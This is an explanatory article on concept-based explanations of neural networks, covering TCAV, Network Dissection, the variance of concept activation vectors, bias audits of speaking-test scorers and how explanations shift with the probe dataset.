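# Concept-based explanations of neural networks, and why their concepts often fail to carry over to new data

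## What a concept-based explanation is, and what it means for a concept to carry over

A concept-based explanation describes the behaviour of a neural network in terms of properties that people can name, such as "striped", "bed" or, for a skin lesion, "blue-whitish veil". Researchers have developed such explanations mainly for image classifiers, where, as Li points out in *Detecting Concepts*, the importance of a single pixel usually means little to a person. To find a concept in a network, a researcher typically collects examples with and without it, passes them through the network, and looks for a pattern in the network's internal numbers that correlates with the concept. These examples form the probe dataset, which is usually different from the data used to train the network.

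*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example. A scene classifier labels a photograph "bedroom", and the explanation is a weighted sum of 37 concepts that begins with bed (+4.2), coffee table (−1.5) and sky (+1.3). Bed is expected, but sky is more surprising, and its weight may reflect the network or only the photographs used to calculate the weights. This uncertainty matters most when someone wants to apply the explanation to photographs from another source.

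### Inside an image classifier

A network that sorts photographs into classes, such as zebra, receives each photograph as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights set during training, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a photograph are called that layer's activations, and each one belongs to a single neuron, or unit. Finally, the network produces one number for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit.

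A layer's list of activations, a, is also a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A linear classifier divides this space with a flat boundary. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and an offset b, and outputs "yes" when the total, w · a + b, is above zero. The weights w form a direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing to the "yes" side. If the "yes" examples are photographs of striped things and the "no" examples are random photographs, w points towards "striped". This direction is called a concept activation vector (CAV), and it is the basis of the best-known concept method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors).

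The gradient is used to test whether the prediction depends on that direction. The gradient of the zebra logit is a list of slopes, one per activation, each giving how fast the logit changes when that activation increases slightly and the others stay fixed. The slope along a direction is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the gradient and the direction. For example, if a layer had only two activations, with gradient (2, −1) and "striped" direction (0.6, 0.8), the slope would be 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit. The slope's sign depends only on the angle between the gradient and the direction, and is positive below 90 degrees and negative above. The result applies to a small step from one photograph, and the gradient may differ for another.

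Cosine similarity measures how similar two directions are. It is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so unrelated directions would give a value of about 0. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) also used cosine similarity to rank images of stripes against a vector for "CEO". The top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO photographs.

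### "Where" and "what"

The usual alternative to a concept explanation is a heat map (or saliency map), which scores each pixel for its influence on the prediction and highlights the influential ones. *CRAFT* (2022), which presents a method for extracting concepts from a network, notes that heat maps show where the influential pixels are but not what the network detected there.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) compares a heat map with a concept-based explanation for a photograph of a woodpecker, the Northern Flicker. The heat map highlighted the head, particularly the black eye and a red stripe, but could not show whether colour or shape had mattered, or how much either counted compared with the feathers. When the researchers traced the prediction back through separate units of the network,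 they found that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the bird's torso. The paper also shows three portraits with the eye region highlighted in each. The network had relied on large irises and round eyes for a small child, and on wrinkles and tear sacs for a person over sixty, a difference that the heat maps do not reveal.

Kim and colleagues measured how much people learn from heat maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word written at the bottom of each, then tested the networks on pictures without the word to find out whether the predictions had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people then studied heat maps from two of these networks. They identified the more important cue 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment is small and covers only two kinds of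 heat map. If anything, the task favoured heat maps, because the caption had its own place in the picture, so showing which part of the picture mattered should have been enough. Concept explanations do not always help people either. In the human experiments of *CRAFT*, its explanations brought a significant improvement in two scenarios out of three.

Heat maps are also local, meaning that each one concerns a single input. Concept explanations can be local or global. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining language models and related models, distinguishes the concepts active in one input from those important for a whole class. For example, no single heat map supports the global statement "Stripes raise the zebra logit for most zebra photographs".

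Researchers can look for concepts after training or build them into the model beforehand. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (2026) defines the first kind of method, called post hoc, as explaining a fixed model by identifying concepts in its internal representations and relating these to its predictions. Post hoc methods suit anyone who has a working classifier and does not want to retrain it, but their explanations may misdescribe the model. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) adds that they can fail when the model never learned the concept. The same paper proposes the best-known built-in design, the concept bottleneck model, which first scores named concepts and then predicts the class from those scores.

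### Network Dissection, the forerunner

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) looked for concepts in single neurons, before TCAV looked for them along directions. The method needs pictures in which people have marked the concepts, so Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, a collection with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. In the convolutional layers of an image network, each unit produces a grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. For each unit, the method sets a threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's activations across the whole collection exceed. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the picture and keeps the regions above the threshold, where the unit "fires".

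They then compare these regions with the outlines of each concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the firing regions and the concept share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas summed over the relevant pictures. If a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500 pixels, and the two overlap on 500, the score is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25. A unit counts as a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04, and if several concepts pass, they name the unit after the highest-scoring one. This threshold is low, since at a score of 0.04, 96% of the combined area belongs to only the unit or only the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

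In the last convolutional layer of one scene classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels for units that had a clear meaning, compared with 91% of human-written labels. Bau and colleagues also applied a random rotation to the 256 units of that layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones. The rotation loses no information, since later layers can undo it exactly, yet the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Single units therefore match nameable concepts far better than random mixtures do. A well-chosen mixture may do better still, and Bau and colleagues note that a concept often corresponds to a combination of several units.

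Later work returns to two limits of the method. First, the method can only give a unit a name that is in Broden, so a neuron that responds to something Broden lacks will look meaningless. Second, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the overlap score does not show whether the unit plays the role of the concept in the prediction, or whether removing the unit would change anything.

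### Domains and domain shift

A domain is a source of data with its own statistics. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark for models that face new kinds of data, defines it as a fixed probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels. The benchmark treats any body of data as a mixture of domains, and a domain shift as a change in their proportions between training and use. The new data may come from a domain that was rare or absent in training.

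Ecologists, for example, place motion-triggered cameras in the wild and use a classifier to identify the animals in the photographs. Each camera is a domain, because the light, colour, angle, background, vegetation and mix of species differ from one site to the next. A classifier trained on some cameras often does badly on photographs from new ones.

Glaucoma is a disease of the optic nerve that doctors can look for in photographs of the back of the eye. In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) trained five standard networks on each of three public collections of these photographs. One collection has strongly saturated orange-red images, another is darker and redder with shading at the border, and the third is yellow-brown. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random diseased eye receives a higher score than a random healthy one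 (0.5 is guessing). The AUC averaged 0.913 on new images from the training collection and 0.702 on the other two. The best colour correction they tried recovered 0.053 of the lost 0.211, so most of the drop has causes that this correction did not address.

These figures concern predictions. An explanation can also fail because the probe dataset may come from a different domain than the training data or the photographs being explained.

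### Four questions in one

"Does the concept generalise?" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one of them may be no answer to the others.

*Vector agreement* is whether two probe datasets yield the same vector for one concept in one model. To measure it, a researcher learns a vector for "striped" from each dataset and computes the cosine similarity of the two. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this for 32 concepts in a scene classifier and found little agreement. Low agreement does not prove that either vector is a bad detector. If both activations in the two-neuron layer above rise whenever stripes are present, one dataset might yield the vector (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), which are perpendicular although each detects stripes. These two vectors would also give opposite explanations, because the gradient in that example was (2, −1), so a step along the first raises the zebra logit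 and a step along the second lowers it.

*Detector transfer* is whether a detector learned on one dataset recognises the same concept in another. Testing this requires concept labels in both datasets, and these are often missing. *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) had two labelled collections of skin images, but it trained and tested its concept detectors within the same collection, so the accuracies it reports don't show whether the detectors transfer. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou applied detectors for eight skin concepts learned on one collection to two others. Those two have no concept labels, so the paper reports how well the concept scores predict malignancy, which is only indirect evidence that the "blue-whitish veil" detector still finds veils.

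The third question is *explanation stability*, or whether the explanation stays the same when the network and concept vector are fixed and only the photographs being explained come from a new domain. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues learned their vectors from one skin collection, computed explanations for images from three others, and found only small differences between a model's home domain and foreign ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues found low vector agreement, but the two results are compatible because they changed the probe dataset and Schwinghammer and colleagues did not. A stable explanation can also be wrong, since a vector that stood for dark skin patches instead of veils from the start could give the same wrong explanation in every domain.

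*Library reuse*, finally, is whether a concept library, a stored set of concepts with their vectors or detectors, can serve another task or another model. For a new task on the same network, the vectors can stay the same. A different network has different neurons, so the old vectors have no meaning in it, and one has to learn new ones from the library's examples. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took 170 concepts from Broden and used them, on a single network, for several tasks that the library was not made for. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of everyday objects and animals, a classifier that used only the concept scores reached 77.7% accuracy, against 88.8% for the original model. On the hundred finer classes of CIFAR-100, it reached 52.0% against 70.1%, a gap they attributed to a library too limited for such distinctions. These accuracies measure how much useful information the scores contain,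 not whether the score named "stripes" still follows stripes, which is a question of detector transfer.

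## The case for concepts defined by examples: how TCAV works

Network Dissection can only name a neuron after a concept that people have already labeled in Broden. Kim and colleagues removed this limit by letting users define a concept with their own examples. Suppose a doctor suspects that a classifier for eye disease relies on scars from laser treatment. The doctor collects a few dozen photographs that show such scars, along with some random photographs, and TCAV uses them to compute a score for how the scars affect a given diagnosis. Nobody has to outline the scars pixel by pixel, and the network's developers need not have thought of them.

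Kim and colleagues wanted a method that requires little or no knowledge of machine learning, works for any concept, leaves the network unchanged, and describes a whole class with one number. This combination is the main argument for TCAV. The concept can be one that nobody labelled in the training data, such as gender, so an auditor can test a suspicion long after training. Examples are also easy to collect; for one test, Kim and colleagues took 30 images per concept from a search engine.

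### From examples to a vector

The procedure starts with a trained network, one of its layers and a class such as zebra. The user passes the concept images and the random images through the network and records the layer's activations for each image. In a convolutional layer, each channel has a grid of activations. TCAV joins these grids into one list, so 512 channels with 14 × 14 grids give 100,352 numbers per image. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups and divides its weight vector w by its length to get the CAV, v, which has length 1.

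TCAV can use several kinds of linear classifier. The original software fits a support vector machine by default, and *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) describes the alternatives. The simplest subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images. This takes no iterative training, and the paper cites a measurement in which it was about 46 times faster than logistic regression.

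A CAV always exists, even for a meaningless concept. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 60 points, such as thirty concept images and thirty random ones, however they are labeled. Separating the training images therefore doesn't show that the concept is meaningful. The classifier's accuracy on images it has not seen is a better test.

Kim and colleagues measured the linear classifier's accuracy at each layer. It was high throughout the network for colours and rose towards the later layers for people and objects, which fits the usual view that later layers combine simple features into complex ones. The accuracy is only a lower bound on what a layer contains, since a concept may be present in a form that no flat boundary can pick out. Concept activation regions, a later method, allow curved boundaries.

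The researchers also checked some CAVs by eye. When they ranked pictures of neckties by similarity to the CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties. They also altered a random image to push the activations as far as possible along a CAV. The CAVs for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies produced patterns that matched those concepts.

### From the vector to a score

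Let h(a) be the zebra logit as a function of the layer's activations a. The conceptual sensitivity of one image is the slope of h along the CAV:

S = lim (h(a + εv) − h(a)) / ε = ∇h(a) · v, as ε goes to 0.

The TCAV score is the fraction of the class's images for which S is positive. A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept raises the zebra logit for nearly all zebra images, a score near 0 means it does so for almost none, and a score near 0.5 indicates no consistent effect.

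Take again a layer with two activations and the "striped" CAV (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Four zebra images have the following gradients:

| Image | Gradient | Conceptual sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 | yes |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 1 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.2 | yes |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2 | no |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1 | yes |

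Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Image 2's sensitivity of 0.2 counts as much as image 1's 2.0, although the same small step raises the logit ten times as much in image 1. Sensitivities of 0.01 for three images and −5 for the fourth would also give a score of 0.75.

*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains that TCAV counts signs because the raw values have no fixed scale. A sensitivity of 2.0 may be large in one layer and small in another. *TCAV Image*, a tutorial for the widely used explanation library Captum, also reports a magnitude next to the sign count. In its example, 50 zebra photographs pass through GoogLeNet, an image classifier. At one layer, "striped" scored 1 with each of two batches of random images, but the magnitudes were 2.20 and 1.08.

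Ignoring the size of the sensitivities can make an irrelevant concept look important. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to predict whether bars in noisy pictures were horizontal or vertical. The bars were also red or green, but their colour was independent of their orientation. The network predicted orientation with 100% accuracy on test pictures. Its activations still contained the colour, so the researchers could learn a colour CAV. TCAV rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers, even though the sensitivities for colour were smaller than those for orientation.

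The proposed remedy, integrated conceptual sensitivity, measures the change in output over a distance instead of the slope at one point. One version subtracts a certain amount λ of the concept from the activations and records how far the output falls, h(a) − h(a − λv), where h is now the predicted probability. It then averages these changes over the class, which preserves their size. Unlike a slope, this measure can show whether adding the concept would raise a probability from 0.1 to 0.9 or only from 0.9 to 0.92. Another version uses a black picture as the starting point, and it no longer rated colour as significant in the bar experiment. However, the result depends on the starting point, which the user has to choose.

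### The significance test

Using random images as the "concept" also produces a CAV, and its score may be high by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the concept's CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new batch of random images. They then apply a two-sided t-test, which divides the difference between the average score and 0.5 by the standard error of the average. They accept the concept as related to the class if the result would be very unlikely were the true average 0.5.

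"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, m. With m = 2, the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. This correction is mild given how people use the method. Testing three concepts at ten layers takes thirty tests, for which the corrected threshold would be about 0.0017.

Schrouff and colleagues, who consulted the developers, note that the published software compares the concept's scores with scores from random CAVs instead of the fixed value 0.5. The conference slides of Kim and colleagues describe the same test. Its result can differ from that of the test against 0.5. Suppose 500 runs for a concept average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error is 0.05 / √500, or about 0.002, so the average is about nine standard errors above 0.5 and easily passes the test against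 that value. Suppose also that 500 random CAVs average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.018, so the gap of 0.02 is not significant. To interpret a score that a paper calls "significant", readers therefore need to know which test was used and how large the score is.

Captum's tutorial uses a third variant of the test. The tutorial trains a classifier to separate "striped" images from random ones, once for each of four random batches, and compares the "striped" scores with the "random" scores from the same four runs. Each run has only two groups, so their scores add up to 1, as with 0.98 and 0.02. The test is therefore close to the original comparison with 0.5, but it counts every run twice.

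In all these versions, each new run changes the random images but keeps the same concept images. If every "striped" photograph also shows grass, the vector may partly represent grass in all 500 runs, and the test will not detect this.

### Relative CAVs

Vectors for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from perpendicular, so both concepts may receive high scores for the same class. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to separate one concept from the other instead of from random images. The resulting vector, called a relative CAV, points from black hair to brown hair. With more than two concepts, they train each against all the others, such as striped textures against dotted and meshed ones. Many of their published results rely on relative CAVs.

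A relative score has to be read differently, because it compares one concept with others. If one computes CAVs as differences of averages without scaling them to length 1, the relative sensitivity is the sensitivity to the first concept minus the sensitivity to the second. An image with sensitivities of 2.0 to stripes and 1.5 to dots has a relative sensitivity of 0.5. So does an image with sensitivities of −0.5 and −1.0, where stripes lower the zebra logit and dots lower it more. A high relative score for stripes therefore means that stripes raise the class's logit more, or lower it less, than the alternatives do.

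### The original evidence

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to GoogLeNet and Inception V3, two image classifiers in wide use at the time. Many results were as expected: red mattered for fire engines, stripes for zebras, and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" was more important than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work, where a visualisation of a dumbbell neuron showed an arm holding the weight. At one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the significance test rejected it. In the results that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

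TCAV also found associations with gender and race, although neither was a label in the training data. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one racial group was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", as other researchers had already observed. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, whereas textures such as stripes already affected the score in earlier layers. Finding such associations is the most persuasive use of TCAV for an auditor, because a heat map would not have identified gender as the cause.

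None of these results can be checked against a known correct answer, so Kim and colleagues designed the experiment with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers to provide one. They trained four networks on data with different amounts of caption noise, p. Here p is the share of captions replaced with a random word, so at p = 0 every caption is correct, and at p = 0.3 each caption has a 30% chance of being replaced. The paper introduces p as controlling the probability that the caption agrees with the class, which suggests that a higher p means better captions, but its examples show the opposite, and the slides of Kim and colleagues label p "caption noise level".

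Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with each network's accuracy on pictures without captions. They learned one CAV from ordinary pictures of the class and another from captions whose surrounding pixels they had shuffled. For cabs, all four networks did well without captions, and the picture concept had a high TCAV score in each. For cucumbers, both accuracy without captions and the picture concept's score rose with the noise. This accuracy is only a rough measure of what a network relies on, because a network that can classify pictures without captions may still use the caption when there is one.

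The heat-map study with 50 people used two of these networks, with 0% and 100% noise. In each of six tasks, a participant saw four images with their heat maps, then rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales. Whenever one of the two kinds of heat map conveyed the right answer, the other did not. In the cab class, people who saw heat maps from the network without noise wrongly judged the caption more important than the picture. The participants never saw TCAV scores, so the study does not show how well people would have understood them.

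The medical test used a model that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most severe). At level 4, TCAV gave high scores to signs that doctors use to diagnose this level and a low score to one that they do not. At level 1, it gave a relatively high score to a kind of aneurysm that indicates a more serious level. The model often misgraded level 1 as level 2, an error consistent with this score. The doctor whom Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1. They did not make this correction, so the case does not establish that the aneurysms caused the error.

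In a smaller experiment, Kim and colleagues altered images to fool the network. It classified a picture of near-random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and a slightly altered non-zebra photograph as a zebra with 99%. The TCAV scores for these images were distributed differently from those for real zebras. The researchers suggest that such a difference could trigger an alert, but do not present it as a sufficient defence.

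### How much the score varies between runs

Repeating a TCAV analysis with new random images produces a slightly different CAV and may produce a different score. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which would support opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. They measure the variability of a CAV as the sum of the variances of its entries, and prove that under mild conditions it falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random images. Their experiments with images, tables, text, and models that combine images and text all show roughly this decline.

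The CAV becomes steadier as N grows, but the variance of the TCAV score stayed about the same in most of the settings tested. The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a small change in the CAV can shift it sharply when some sensitivities are close to zero. If image 3 in the zebra example had the same gradient as image 2, (1, −0.5), the CAV (0.6, 0.8) would make all four sensitivities positive and the score would be 1. Another batch of random images might yield the CAV (0.4, 0.92), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the first. The sensitivities of images 2 and 3 would then change from 0.2 to −0.06, and the score would drop to 0.5.

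Wenkmann and Garreau call such images borderline points. Because all images share one CAV, borderline points tend to flip together, and averaging over more zebra photographs does not remove the flips. In theory, an image stops flipping once the CAV is precise enough, unless its true sensitivity is exactly zero. The experiments used at most 300 random images per CAV, so some of the images that flipped might settle with more random images.

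They recommend using as many random images as possible for one CAV to get a stable vector. To get a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the images among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the second recommendation. They treat the CAV as a random vector, because it depends on which examples one draws, and model the sensitivity of one image as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is the total number of examples. A single run then gives a positive sign with probability Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Since Φ(0) = 0.5, a neutral concept (μ = 0) gives a positive sign with probability 0.5, however many examples one collects.

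With a fixed number of images, averaging over more runs reduces the variance of the score but biases it towards 0.5, even when the concept has a real effect. Each run uses fewer images, so its CAV is noisier and more of the directional derivatives have the wrong sign.

α-TCAV uses all the images for a single CAV and replaces the yes-or-no vote of each zebra image with a graded one, Φ(κS/τ). Here τ is the standard deviation that S would have over repeated draws of the examples, which one can estimate from the variation of the CAV's entries, and κ sets how sharp the vote is. A sensitivity far from zero still counts as nearly 0 or 1, while one close to zero counts as about 0.5. As κ grows, the method turns back into ordinary TCAV. Schnoor and colleagues single out two settings. With κ = 1, the vote is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, given no prior opinion about it. With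 κ = 1/√(s − 1), the vote has the same average as s separate runs, and its variance is no larger.

In the modified zebra example, suppose each entry of the CAV varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then τ is 0.2 times the length of the gradient, so τ is 0.22 for images 2 and 3. With κ = 1 and the CAV (0.6, 0.8), each of these images has a vote of 0.81. With the CAV (0.4, 0.92), each has a vote of 0.39. The class score falls from 0.91 to 0.70, whereas the ordinary TCAV score fell from 1 to 0.5.

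The table uses the formulas of Schnoor and colleagues to give the mean and standard deviation of the vote for one image with a budget of 400 examples, first for a neutral concept and then for one with a weak positive effect (μ/σ = 0.05).

| Method | Neutral concept | Weak positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| One CAV, yes-or-no vote | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.84 ± 0.37 |
| Five CAVs from 80 examples each, averaged | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.67 ± 0.21 |
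| One CAV, graded vote matched to five runs | 0.50 ± 0.18 | 0.67 ± 0.16 |
| One CAV, graded vote with κ = 1 | 0.50 ± 0.29 | 0.76 ± 0.24 |

The matched version is better than averaging five runs because it has the same mean with a smaller spread and needs one CAV instead of five. The version with κ = 1 varies more but is easier to interpret. Neither becomes steady for a neutral concept as the number of examples grows, because τ shrinks along with S. With κ = 1, a neutral concept is equally likely to produce any vote between 0 and 1, much as a p-value is when there is no effect, so a single high vote is weak evidence. The original recipe of 500 runs also gives a stable average, but it requires training 500 classifiers.

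Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on photographs of birds, with ten attributes, ten species and 250 repeated draws for each setting. The matched version had the lowest variance of the four and closely followed the average of five runs. The ranking of the concepts hardly changed, so the graded vote adds little for someone who only wants to know which concept matters most for a class. It is more useful for judging how far to trust a score near 0.5.

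The same experiment shows an error that smoothing cannot correct. Some attributes are more common in certain species, so a vector that separates all birds with the attribute from all birds without it may partly separate the species. Schnoor and colleagues computed a second vector by comparing birds within each species and averaging the results. The fraction of positive sensitivities could differ considerably between the two vectors. A larger sample makes the first vector more precise but does not bring it closer to the second.

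### Looking for bias in automated speaking tests

CAVs are also useful outside image classification, and they suit bias audits because the auditor can choose the concept. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) examined two systems that mark the spoken English of language learners. These marks can affect immigration and employment, and should not depend on a speaker's gender, age or first language. One system uses the language model BERT and receives only a transcript, while the other uses the speech recognition model Whisper and also receives the audio. The main data came from a business English test that human examiners had marked from 0 to 6, with 1,657 speakers in the training set.

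The systems output a mark instead of a class, so Labroo and colleagues replaced the TCAV score with the average cosine similarity between the CAV and the gradient of the mark. A similarity of zero means the mark does not respond to the concept, and a positive similarity means more of the concept raises the mark. They report one minus this similarity. The approach comes from earlier work by Wei and colleagues, who had checked it by building a bias against speakers of one first language into a marking system and using the approach to detect it.

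Labroo and colleagues distinguish a concept's presence in the activations from its influence on the mark. A linear classifier recovered gender with 85% accuracy at the layer of the Whisper system where they found the most information about speakers, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 57% and 52% in the two layers of the BERT system. The difference is plausible, since a voice reveals more about gender than a transcript does. Yet the Whisper system's mark barely responded to gender, with an average similarity of −0.02, so the classifier's accuracy alone would have misled an auditor about gender's influence on the mark.

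The accuracies call for some caution because Labroo and colleagues report them for the same speakers they used to train the classifiers. The Whisper layer has 2,048 activations, more than the number of speakers, so a linear classifier could fit many arbitrary labels. The BERT layers have 600 and 20 activations. Layer size may therefore explain part of the difference between the systems, although Labroo and colleagues limited this effect by penalizing large weights.

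As a control, they tested a concept that should raise the mark, proficiency at or above A2 (an elementary level on the European scale). In the BERT system, the similarity was 0.19 at the earlier layer and 0.54 at the later one, so the method detected the expected influence. The values were 0.09 and 0.48 for "first language Dutch", and −0.03 and −0.10 for "first language Gujarati". The later BERT layer also showed a slight negative value for female speakers, −0.11, but the classifier used to derive that vector did barely better than guessing, so the vector may have little to do with gender.

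Labroo and colleagues also tried to get cleaner vectors using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero. Concepts were easier to recover from this list. But when the researchers translated the resulting vectors back into the original activations, the measured influence mostly shrank, and the value for Dutch at the later BERT layer fell from 0.48 to 0.08. The autoencoder learns to reproduce the activations, and its training does nothing to preserve the directions that affect the mark. The researchers conclude that the autoencoder does not improve the measurement of bias.

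The original value of 0.48 is not proof of bias in favour of Dutch speakers either. Human examiners gave the Dutch speakers in the data an average mark of 4.46, compared with 3.64 for everyone else, so a vector that separates the two groups may partly point towards good English. One way to test this would be to learn the vector from Dutch and other speakers with equal marks, much as Schnoor and colleagues compared birds within a species.

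## The case that explanations describe the example dataset as much as the model

The Dutch example shows how a vector can also encode whatever else distinguishes the concept examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues raise this as a general objection to concept-based explanations. They kept one network fixed, changed only the probe dataset, and found that the explanations from three methods changed greatly. They conclude that an explanation holds only for images from the same distribution as the probe dataset. If they are right, no single set of concept vectors can work across many domains.

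### One classifier, two probe datasets

The network was a ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe datasets were ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Both belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

Baseline, the simplest of the three methods, is a logistic regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts that people marked in each image. It uses nothing from inside the network. A penalty sets most of the regression's weights to zero, and the concepts with the largest weights serve as the explanation of the class. The table lists these concepts for four of the paper's ten randomly chosen scenes.

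| Scene | Explanation from ADE20k | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper |

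Some of these differences may arise because an explanation can only use concepts that the probe dataset labels. Others must have another cause, because both datasets label dogs and chairs, yet "dog" helps to explain corn fields only when the probe dataset is Pascal, and "chair" helps to explain legislative chambers only when it is ADE20k.

The second method Ramaswamy and colleagues tested was Network Dissection. They compared the labels it gave 123 neurons using ADE20k with those it gave using Pascal. The labels were very different for 60 neurons according to the main text, or 69 according to the appendix, which lists them. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled a "pool table" detector with ADE20k and a "horse" detector with Pascal. Other pairs of labels were near-synonyms, such as "autobus" and "bus".

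A neuron may respond to both pool tables and horses, with each dataset revealing only one of the two concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the label from one dataset also passed the 0.04 threshold on the other, and found that it did for only 7 of the 69 neurons. That count may be too low. Nine of the neurons were labeled "bus" with Pascal and something else with ADE20k, and all nine scored 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20k. But ADE20k seems to label buses "autobus", so these zeros may only reflect the difference in names. The two datasets still gave these nine neurons conflicting labels, because another ADE20k label scored higher than "autobus".

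For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned CAVs for 32 concepts that appear in more than 1% of the images, using the 512 activations in the layer before the output. The vectors detected their concepts well on the dataset they were learned from, with a mean AUC of 92.0% for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.087 (the paper's text gives 0.078, but its table gives 0.087, and the 32 individual values average 0.0875). "Ceiling" had the highest similarity, 0.267, and "rock" the lowest, −0.024.

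### How low is a similarity of 0.087?

*Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (Cai, Fan and Jiang, 2013) quantifies how close random directions are to perpendicular. The angle between two random directions in n dimensions varies around 90 degrees with a standard deviation of about 1/√n radians, as *On the distribution of angles between the N shortest vectors* (2010) explains. With 512 activations, the standard deviation is 0.044 radians, or 2.5 degrees, and the cosine similarity varies around zero with the same standard deviation of 0.044.

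The mean of 0.087 is thus about two standard deviations above zero, the expected value for a random pair. Eighteen of the 32 concepts lie within two standard deviations of zero, where about 95% of random pairs would fall. The other fourteen are all positive, whereas random pairs would fall on both sides of zero, so the vectors from the two datasets have something in common, but not much. A similarity of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, and even the two "ceiling" vectors are about 75 degrees apart.

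Vectors for different concepts can be more similar than that. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) learned CAVs for Broden objects in a larger network, ResNet50, and found a similarity of 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". The networks and layers differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that CAVs for two concepts learned from the same kind of photograph may be more similar than CAVs for one concept learned from two different kinds.

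Ramaswamy and colleagues do not report how similar two vectors would be if each came from a different half of ADE20k. Without this control, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the change of dataset and how much from sampling error, which Wenkmann and Garreau showed can be large when there are few examples.

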